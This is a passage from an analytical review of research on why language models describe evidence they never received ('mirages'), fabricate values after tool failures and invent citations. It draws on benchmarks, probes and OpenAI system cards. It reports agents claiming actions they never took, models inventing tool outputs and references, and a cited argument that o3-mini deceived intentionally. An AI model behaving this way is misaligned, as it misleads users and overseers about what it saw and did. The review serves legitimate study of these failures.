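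A more serious problem with using these experiments to explain how today's assistants behave is that models can learn to do without evidence even when their training examples include all of it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) studied models that are given evidence and asked to decide whether a claim is true. After standard fine-tuning, the models tended to keep giving verdicts when the evidence was taken away, relying on what they already knew. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the paper's score for dependence on evidence was 10.75 after standard fine-tuning and 99.06 when training also included examples with the evidence removed.

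Unlike in the X-ray experiment, training with missing evidence fixed the problem here. In the fact-checking examples, the target apparently changed along with the evidence, so training rewarded the model for noticing that the evidence was gone. Removing the evidence does harm when the confident claim stays in place, as it does when a web page loses its table.

An assistant that cites a missing table may therefore have learned to do so from damaged web pages, from post-training examples that always included their evidence, or from both. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces hallucinations to pretraining, post-training and the way a model handles a particular prompt. The X-ray and code experiments show that missing evidence can cause the habit, but not how much of the habit in a commercial assistant comes from it.

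Post-training could also remove much of what pretraining taught. The packing experiment can't show whether it does, because it tested the models straight after pretraining. Banerjee and colleagues cut references to earlier exams by a factor of three or more with fewer than 20,000 pairs of reports, but they knew exactly which fault to correct and had a list of words for finding it. The makers of a general assistant have thousands of faults to correct, and a reference to a nonexistent table is easy to miss in an otherwise good answer.

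## Models that describe evidence they were never given

When a question refers to an image that wasn't provided, commercial assistants often describe one anyway. The text-only model from Asadi and colleagues did the same with X-rays, but commercial assistants do it without special training.

Asadi and colleagues count a response as a mirage if it describes visual content that nobody supplied, without expressing doubt, mentioning that the image is missing or presenting the description as hypothetical. The same definition works for a missing table or file. A mirage is a hallucination in the broad sense, because nothing the model received supports it. But Asadi and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for details that a model invents about a real input or task, including made-up citations.

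Suppose a user pastes in the article on evening walks. If the pasted text includes Table 1, which shows a drop of 7 points for people over 60, a model that reports 9 points is hallucinating in this narrower sense, and checking the answer for accuracy would catch the mistake. If the table is missing and the model reports that Table 1 shows a drop of 7 points, the answer is a mirage, and the same check would miss it because the number is right.

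### Questions about images that aren't there

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues published Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates. They sent models the questions without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and said there were 98 people in a crowd.

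Most models produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions when the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence. People often use this instruction when they test image models. It is supposed to make answers more careful, but it also implies that there is an image. A false note that the message had one attachment raised the rates too. These higher rates partly measure how readily a model accepts a prompt's suggestion that there is an image when its input contains none. This tendency still matters in practice because software can report an attachment that failed to upload.

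The scoring was crude. GPT-5 acted as judge and checked only whether a response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage, even if it was a refusal to diagnose on safety grounds. A long description of an imaginary scan would not count as one if it included a single word of doubt.

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter judge, which had a caption of the image the model had received. They gave ten open models either a blank image or a real image that didn't fit the question. Before any corrective training, the models produced mirages in 45% to 88% of cases. These rates aren't directly comparable with Phantom-0's, because a blank or mismatched image is not quite the same as no image.

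Mirages are often correct. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical questions with five possible answers each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and about 44% without them. Random guessing would score 20%. Across four models and six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues found that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. That range slightly overstates how well the models do without images, because one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, half of which random guessing would get right.

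GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in this comparison when the prompt included a sentence telling it that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Without that sentence, it did better in 23 of the 30 subjects on one benchmark and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has a cautious guessing mode and a separate mode in which it behaves as if it could see the image. This is a lot to conclude from one model and one wording, especially as the sentence also told the model to rely on its knowledge and explain its choice. But if the result holds more widely, training that rewarded correct answers to such questions while the images were missing would also reward answering as if the model could see them.

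### What probes read inside the models

A model could also ignore an image it did receive, and nobody could tell from the answer. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

They first ran each question with and without its image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image as mirage-like. If the model noticed that the image was missing, they labelled the response with the image as normal. They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every question, because slight rewording sometimes changed the label. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels.

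As a model processes its input, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Ben-Levi and colleagues recorded them at four places in every layer:

- the output of each attention head, which brings in information from elsewhere in the context
- the output of the attention step as a whole
- the output of the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately
- the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to and passes on

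A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict the label from these numbers. The simplest one computes

$$p(\text{mirage-like}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, *b* is a constant and $\sigma$ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

On the paired questions from three benchmarks combined, this probe predicted the label from the residual stream with 72% accuracy in Ovis and 61% in Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses scored 65% and 52%, so the activations hold some information that the words don't, but not much. Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 92% and 77%. The labels also came from comparing the runs with and without the image, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

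The labels are uncertain, because a model might correctly guess that a scan is normal without seeing it, then read the real scan properly and give the same answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that two mechanisms produce mirages. In one, which they call a spurious image, the model forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from it. In the other, textual bias, the model answers from its general knowledge and the wording of the question, without using visual information. With the missing table on evening walks, a model would similarly either represent an invented table and read "60" from it, or write "60" because sentences like that often end that way.

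The evidence for two mechanisms comes mostly from differences between benchmarks. The probes usually did best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. According to GPT-5-mini, 98% of the mirage-like examples there were questions that a person couldn't answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the text of a question *Q* helps Ovis towards the correct answer $a^*$:

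$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing)$$

Here $Q_\varnothing$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". The average was 1.20 and 0.30 on the other two datasets but -0.41 on VQA-RAD, where reading the question made the correct answer less likely. If the text of the radiology questions doesn't help, textual bias is a poor explanation for the mirages on VQA-RAD.

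Another result from Ben-Levi and colleagues counts against this account. If the two mechanisms blur each other's signal, probes trained on only one kind of question should do better, but they didn't. VQA-RAD also differs in format from the other two benchmarks, which are multiple-choice. The researchers call the two mechanisms a hypothesis, and they didn't test whether altering the activations would change the answers.

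### How OpenAI's models changed between versions

The clearest record of how one developer's models changed comes from system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI gave the model questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, with the charts removed. It also tested the model with its browsing tools disabled and on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI repeated the tests in December 2025 for its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2. The table shows failure rates for the reasoning versions of these models.

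| Test | o3 (August 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.1 (December 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, flexible answer format | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% |
| Missing charts, strict answer format | Not separated | Not separated | 34% | 89% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

The August figures for missing charts do not separate the two formats. They count responses that a grader classed as deceptive, while the December test measured whether the model attempted an answer, so the rise from 9% to 34% may not be real. Comparisons within the same month are more reliable.

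GPT-5's improvement over o3 followed training aimed at these situations. OpenAI removed images and other important content from requests, broke the tools, and rewarded the model for responding that it couldn't do the task. The effect seems to have been fairly narrow. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions with no proper answer, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, only a little more than o3's 44%.

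GPT-5.2 was much worse than GPT-5.1 at noticing missing charts. OpenAI partly blames prompts that required a strict format, such as a single integer, which left no room to mention that the chart was missing. But strict formats made no difference to GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.2 must have been more likely to follow them. Even with flexible formats, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1's.

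Between the same two versions, the rate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. That rate covers many kinds of deception, including false claims about tools and made-up citations, so it can fall even as a model gets worse at handling missing images.

The OpenAI and Phantom-0 figures all describe models that are about a year old or older, and later models may behave very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports that on health questions the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that might be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a possible rise in fabricated facts, although the company suspected that removing personal details from the test conversations had caused false alarms. Neither result is a substitute for repeating the missing-chart test on newer models.

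### Failed tools and actions that never happened

An assistant that uses tools has more ways to end up without evidence, because a link may not open or a database may return nothing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash in September 2026 for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, but the tool never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for not giving one.

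| What the tool returned | Misleading responses |
|---|---|
| "Success", with a redaction marker in place of the value | 45.3% |
| "Success", with unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "Success", without the field that held the value | 14.0% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
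| An error or timeout | 0% |

The top two rows probably overstate how often the model invented something, because Sethi and colleagues also counted answers that repeated the redaction marker or the garbled characters. An account balance of "#Zx!!" is unlikely to mislead anyone. The later rows are closer to the case of a lost table, and their rates are much lower. Still, the difference between a reported error and a silent one is large, and three other models showed the same general pattern of fabrication, with higher rates for the smaller ones.

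The models also almost never hedged. Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. The models may have learned this tone from authors who could see their evidence, but post-training that favoured confident answers would have the same effect.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford tested four agents on longer tasks with real files, databases and web requests. They arranged for something to fail in each of 2,100 runs, and 17% of the runs ended with a confident answer that was wrong or unsupported. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It was 38% when a tool returned only part of the data, and 13% to 15% when a tool refused access.

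In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the full table came to $48,750. The agent added up real numbers without noticing that others were missing, so this isn't strictly a mirage. The remaining rows still gave a believable total, which may be why partial data did much more harm here than in the bank-account test, where the cut removed the only relevant number.

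Kaynar and colleagues then changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Fabrication occurred in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16% when it returned an explicit denial. Tables lost from web pages are more like the silent failures, because extraction tools usually leave no message marking the gap.

Agents also report things they haven't done. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), one agent skipped the snapshot that would have shown it a web page, said it could see the reservation details, and used them to create two real calendar events. Another agent sent an email that mentioned an attached handbook but had no attachment. OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it hadn't.

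Claims about running code can have the same fault. In a post about OpenAI's o3-mini, Halstead and Westover give the example of asking the model to execute a program exactly as written and report the result, which it cannot do. They argue that the model's written reasoning reveals intentional deception, and that OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules could predictably cause this deception. They also suggest other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them.

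Pretraining could teach this habit even if text extraction preserved every table. When a programmer writes "I ran this and got 42" on a forum, the claim may well be true, but the page never included a record of the run. A model that imitates the post learns to report an action it has no record of.

### Possible sources of the habit

Missing evidence in web text is only one possible cause of mirages, and other explanations lead to different predictions. Asadi and colleagues attribute mirages to joint training on images and text, in which a model can often predict the answer from the question alone and so learns to neglect the image. Post-training could also be responsible, if it rewards answering more than admitting that something is missing.

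| Source | Models that process only text | Models before post-training | Newer versions of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text with missing evidence | Also describe missing inputs | Already do it | Improve if developers repair the text |
| Joint image-text training | Do it less, or not at all | Do it once they have trained on images | Get worse with more training in which every question has its image |
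| Post-training that rewards answers | Do it if their post-training was similar | Do it less | Change in either direction when the rewards change |

Phantom-0 tested only assistants that process images, so it can't show whether text-only models would do better. In the tool experiments, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which process only text, also presented values that their tools hadn't supplied. Image training therefore isn't necessary for this behavior, but these models had been through both web pretraining and post-training, so either could still explain it.

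Giving Phantom-0 to text-only assistants would be an obvious next step, but the results could be misleading because developers may have trained these assistants to reply that they can't view images. A low mirage rate would then reflect that training, and would be weak evidence about the effect of image training.

Neither Asadi and colleagues nor Ben-Levi and colleagues tested the same model before and after post-training, and it seems no one else has either. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that mirages begin in reinforcement learning as a shortcut to correct answers. A high rate of mirages before post-training would count against that suggestion. It wouldn't prove that missing evidence in the training text was the cause, because a pretrained model continues a question as a document would, usually with an answer.

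Mirages may not require any missing evidence in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a model trained only on questions with the correct image never learns what to do without one. This fits the explanation based on image training, but the argument is theoretical and doesn't show how many mirages in existing models come from such training.

Comparisons between versions show that post-training has a strong effect. The rate fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5 after OpenAI had rewarded the model for admitting failure. But a habit that post-training can suppress may still have started in pretraining. The later rise for GPT-5.2 is more suggestive of a post-training cause, since OpenAI connects it with a stronger tendency to follow formatting instructions, which is something post-training teaches.

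OpenAI says models may learn deception from deceptive text in the pretraining data and from reinforcement learning that rewards them for fooling their graders. Deceptive text isn't quite the same as text with missing evidence, because the author of a page that lost its table was usually being honest.

Comparing model versions is also becoming less useful for telling these sources apart. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the company's alignment improvements for that model ranged from the pretraining data mix to the grading in reinforcement learning. If Astra produces fewer mirages than its predecessors, either change could be the reason.

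## Whether missing evidence explains fabricated citations

When people ask a model for references, it sometimes lists papers that don't exist, complete with authors, journals and page numbers. Training on many citations without the cited material is a plausible cause, but other explanations have more direct support. Missing evidence seems more likely to explain a different fault, in which a model writes "as the table shows" when there is no table.

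### Four faults that look alike

If a model writes that a short walk after dinner lowers blood pressure and cites a source, the citation can go wrong in four ways.

| Fault | What a reader finds | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | No such paper exists | Search for the title |
| Wrong details | The paper exists, but has a different year or different authors | Compare each detail with the publisher's record |
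| Unsupported claim | The paper exists, but it is about swimming | Read the paper |
| Bad web address | The page doesn't open | Find out whether it ever existed |

A cited web address can fail because of link rot, meaning it once worked but no longer does, or because it was invented and never worked. Studies don't always count these cases separately, which is one reason the rates they report differ so much.

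### How often models invent references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) checked 69,557 citations against three databases of scholarly papers. The citations came from ten small and mid-sized models without web search. By the paper's main measure, the share of hallucinated citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates are a poor guide to how many papers the models made up. Each citation received a score out of 100 for its match with a real paper, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. Citations scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated, but 58% of them scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations in that range, and it found that 71 were real. With a cutoff of 65, the hallucination rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

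Only 6.0% of the hallucinated citations scored below 30, the audit's category for outright fabrication. That figure is probably too low, because an invented title that overlaps by half with a real one gets 30 points, and a matching year raises the score to 50, which counts in the audit as a "near miss" of a real paper.

The overall rates also combine different tasks. In one task, models had to recall papers from memory. In that task, 74.1% of citations failed when the prompt asked for recent work, compared with 55.0% for classic work. Both figures are above the overall rate of 41.7%, presumably because that rate includes citations that models picked from a list in the prompt.

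The appendix shows that the prompts in a third task told the models not to cite papers, authors or references, so the task can't show whether models cite unseen evidence out of habit. No model gave a recognisable citation in 3,030 responses, and Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication and that models have no intrinsic tendency towards it. But the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. Testing for the habit would require prompts that neither request nor forbid citations, and the audit has none.

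Newer models still fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) included five models released in 2026, and 35.3% of their responses were fabricated, while 31.8% were correct in every detail checked. Across all 26 models, the fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to answer. A low rate can be misleading when a model often declines. If a model fabricates a tenth of all its responses but answers only half the questions, a fifth of the references it gives are fabricated.

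Web search doesn't fully solve the problem. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, April 2026) describes a test in which three models with search tools wrote references for 931 real papers, given each paper's title and authors. The references had to be in BibTeX, a format that scientists use to manage citations. Because every paper existed, this mostly tested details. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct.

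If the wrong fields were scattered at random, fewer than a quarter of the references would have been fully correct. The actual share was higher, so the errors must cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the authors, title and venue were often wrong together, as happens when a model describes a different paper from the one requested.

The models' accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. However, popular papers are also easier to find with a search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for AI papers published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026. Its training data ended before either group appeared, so memory can't explain the drop. The researchers attribute it to search engines being slow to index new papers.

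### Invented web addresses

Assistants that search the web usually cite web addresses instead of full references. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses cited by ten systems. When an address didn't work, they checked whether the Wayback Machine had ever saved a copy. If it had, they classed the address as a dead link; if it hadn't, they classed it as invented. The table shows five of the systems.

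| System | Invented | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues describe the rates of invention as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate them, because a real page that nobody saved counts as invented. The Internet Archive had no copy of nearly four in ten dead pages in Pew's sample. If it lacked the same share of dead pages here, unsaved pages would account for all the apparently invented addresses from Claude and from OpenAI's deep research, but only about a quarter of those from Gemini's deep research and none from GPT-4o. This adjustment may be too large, since search engines tend to return recent pages, which the archive covers better.

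Rates are lower in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Using the same categories as Rao and colleagues, they classed 1% to 2% of cited addresses as invented. Some of these addresses had come from the search results, so they were presumably real pages that the archive had missed.

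Unsupported claims were much more common than invented addresses. Amani and colleagues split the assistants' answers into individual claims and compared each with the pages that the assistant had cited or retrieved. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of those pages, and these claims scored lowest for factual accuracy. An assistant can therefore cite only working addresses and still make many claims that its sources don't support.

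### Fabricated references in published papers

Some fabricated references end up in the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. Even before ChatGPT, some references couldn't be matched because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study measured how far the unmatched share had risen above that earlier level.

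By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025. The method can't identify which individual references are fabricated, but it doesn't attribute to language models the errors that people were already making. The excess was larger in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use.

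Two smaller studies checked suspicious references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. A program flagged 4,104 references whose titles it couldn't match, and the researchers then searched for those works. They found at least one bad reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half of those 275 papers came from EMNLP, where 3.7% of papers were affected.

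The total of 295 is a lower bound, because the program checked only references that mentioned arXiv or certain conferences. It also combines two faults, because Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as bad if they couldn't find the work, or if they found a similar work but at least two key details were wrong.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. It found no untraceable references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, across 13 of 353 papers.

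All these rates are far below the rates found in tests of models. Most authors still choose most of their own references, and some check what a model suggests. The published rates reflect only the fabricated citations that people fail to catch, so they are a poor measure of how often models fabricate them.

### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

Any explanation has to answer two questions: why the model doesn't know the right reference, and why it gives one anyway.

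A common answer to the first is that references are rare, arbitrary facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proves a lower limit on how often a model will invent facts of this kind. Let *M* be the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. Then

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

where miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. According to *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the small terms are negligible for realistic amounts of data.

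The proof uses a statistical result that the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once. About 20% of further birthday statements would be about people the model has never encountered. A calibrated model has to assign such statements about 20% of its probability. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

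The paper makes an exception for fabricated references, although people often use this argument to explain them. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs and in several online indexes. Since most references appear more than once, the theorem doesn't imply that a model must get them wrong. The paper suggests limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model has to store a great deal besides the titles of papers.

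This exception applies only if the repetitions are in the training data. Suppose 40 papers cite a study, but only four of them are in the training set and only one of those four still has its reference list. The reference then appears once, unless the data also includes an index or a CV that lists it. Developers who strip out bibliographies, as Marin does, may therefore make fabricated references more likely by making real ones rarer. This is an inference from the theorem. If it is right, missing evidence does contribute to fabrication, but because the model fails to retain real references rather than because it learns to bluff.

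In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". They show that a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, minus some correction terms. They also list false statements in the training data as a cause of errors. Missing evidence doesn't fit that category well, because a true claim such as "deaths fell by 20%" is still true when the table supporting it is missing.

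Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing to how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 30% sure of a reference therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

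They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the threshold is *t* and the model is right with probability *p*, its average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point, and the guess that was worth 0.3 points is now worth -0.4.

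### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Another possible cause of fabricated citations is the example answers that developers use in post-training. If an example states a fact that the model hasn't learned, it trains the model to make a claim it has no basis for. Many researchers suspect that this makes the model more likely to make such claims in general.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

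The copies learned the unknown facts slowly, and their accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many they had learned. By the end of training, a copy trained only on unknown facts answered 55.8% of questions about facts that the original model had known reliably, compared with 98.4% for a copy trained only on reliably known facts. The damage came mostly from long training, since the copy trained on unknown facts still scored 95.6% if training stopped when accuracy peaked on a separate set of questions.

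Fine-tuning on new facts could encourage hallucinations because the model learns to assert things, or because new facts disrupt old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate these explanations by teaching models made-up facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes as names. If the model were learning to assert things, both kinds should do similar harm. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

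Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference between similar names is a main cause. That is convincing for the facts they tested, but both studies tested facts the model had learned before fine-tuning. A fabricated reference usually concerns something the model never learned well. A model could retain everything it had learned and still become more likely to answer questions about things it hadn't, and these experiments wouldn't detect that change.

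*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models, when asked about something unfamiliar, imitated the answers they had seen for unfamiliar training examples. If this is right, example answers full of references that the model doesn't recognise could teach it to make up references. This would be a smaller-scale version of the missing-evidence argument, with post-training rather than web text as the cause.

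### Where the explanations disagree

Missing evidence has one main weakness as an explanation for fabricated references: bibliographies are plain text, so extraction tools that mangle tables can often keep them intact. A model can therefore learn what a complete reference looks like from millions of good examples.

Repairing the training text would also leave part of the problem unsolved. Researchers have usually read the works they cite, but the model is given only the titles. Training on each reference therefore rewards the model for naming a work whose text it doesn't have, even when the citing paper's tables, footnotes and links are all intact.

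The explanations make different predictions about several things.

| | Rare facts and rewarded guesses | Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts | Missing evidence in web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | A complete reference to a work that doesn't exist, or one with wrong details | A confident answer to a question the model can't answer | "As the table shows" with no table, or a superscript 14 with no list |
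| Errors about rarely cited works | More common | More common | More common |
| Models before post-training | Already make the error | Make it less often | Already make the error |
| What should help | Repeating references, and giving credit for "I don't know" | Stopping training earlier, or removing unfamiliar facts | Restoring the evidence, or marking the gap |

Most of the available evidence concerns how often a work appears in the training data. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and used each paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appeared in that data. Nineteen of the references were entirely invented. The other 81 matched the real references more closely as citation counts rose (a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale), and the match was nearly word for word above about 1,000 citations.

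The 0.75 correlation leaves out wholly invented references, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citation record to compare. It therefore describes wrong details in references to real papers better than fabrication. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar thresholds, with recall starting to replace guesswork at about 90 citations and levelling off at about 1,200. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. That makes sense if many documents mention a paper's title and authors but few give its page numbers.

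The same pattern appears in studies that don't use citation counts. In Naser's audit, 26.6% of citations failed in AI and language processing, which are heavily represented online, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that the share of invented references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Few documents had mentioned the newest papers when the models were trained.

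Models are also less likely to repeat an invented reference than a real one when asked the same question again. When Naser ran each prompt three times, 88.9% of the citations that a model gave at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. A model would behave this way if it sampled its guess from many possible references, much as it would guess a figure from a table it hadn't seen.

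These results are strong evidence that models fabricate references when they haven't memorized the real ones well. They are weak evidence against the hypothesis that training on text with missing evidence causes fabrication, because under that hypothesis, too, models would fabricate only the references they hadn't memorized. Frequency in the training data explains why a model hasn't memorized a reference, but it doesn't explain why the model gives one anyway.

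The form of the errors is more informative. The fabricated citations in these studies have titles, authors, journals and years, as one would expect from a model that had learned from intact bibliographies. The radiology models trained on reports with missing scans instead mentioned earlier exams that weren't there. But the citation studies all asked for references, so complete ones were almost the only possible result. None counted how often a model writes "as Table 3 shows" without including a table, or uses numbered citations without a reference list, when the prompt doesn't mention sources.

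The two errors can also be connected. A model asked for a research report may write numbered citations in the text out of habit, because reports have them, and then have to supply a list of references at the end. If it can't remember suitable works, it may invent some.

Differences between developers suggest that post-training is the main reason models answer instead of declining. In Naser's audit, the failure rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. The companies probably train on much the same public web, so extraction damage is unlikely to explain these opposite trends, although their pretraining data may also have changed in ways outsiders can't see.

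Given these findings, missing evidence in web text is probably a minor cause of complete but fabricated references. It may matter more for empty pointers, which hardly anyone has measured.

### When fabrications become training text

Later models may train on published papers that cite nonexistent studies, and existing checks remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also checked the published versions in PubMed Central of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

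Some fabricated references then get their own entries in Google Scholar, which creates entries even for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. An author who searches for the title may take the entry as confirmation that the work exists. Sakai and colleagues therefore warn that a fabricated reference doesn't prove that the citing author used AI, since the author may have copied it from a database.

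Bienz and colleagues traced one seemingly untraceable title to a document on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. Somebody had posted it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline. The document had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Somebody later uploaded 40 similar papers under the same profile.

Zhao and colleagues expect a loop in which future models learn today's fabricated citations, but they don't estimate its effect on a trained model. Their figures allow a rough upper limit on the share of arXiv references affected. In August 2025, arXiv gained an estimated 3,353 nonexistent references. If every month since January 2023 had added as many, the total would be about 107,000, or 0.24% of the 44.1 million arXiv references in the study. The true share must be lower because the rate had been rising since 2023, and a training set that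 also includes older papers would dilute it further.

This limit covers only fabricated references that the study could detect, and its method tends to miss those that have spread. The method accepts a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it would count a fabrication as real if enough authors had copied it. A model is most likely to memorise fabrications of this kind.

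So far, models don't seem to memorise many fabricated citations. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that models rarely repeated fabrications already in the literature and usually invented new ones. A fabrication that appears in one paper is hard to memorise for the same reason that an obscure real paper is.

The loop could still work less directly. Each new fabrication adds a reference that appears only once, and a larger share of such references raises the lower limit on hallucination derived in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. If fabrications make up a fraction of a percent of references, the increase would be tiny. It would matter more in collections like SSRN, where nearly 2% of references were already nonexistent by August 2025, and on the wider web, which has no comparable index for counting them.

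## Removing, repairing or marking documents with missing evidence

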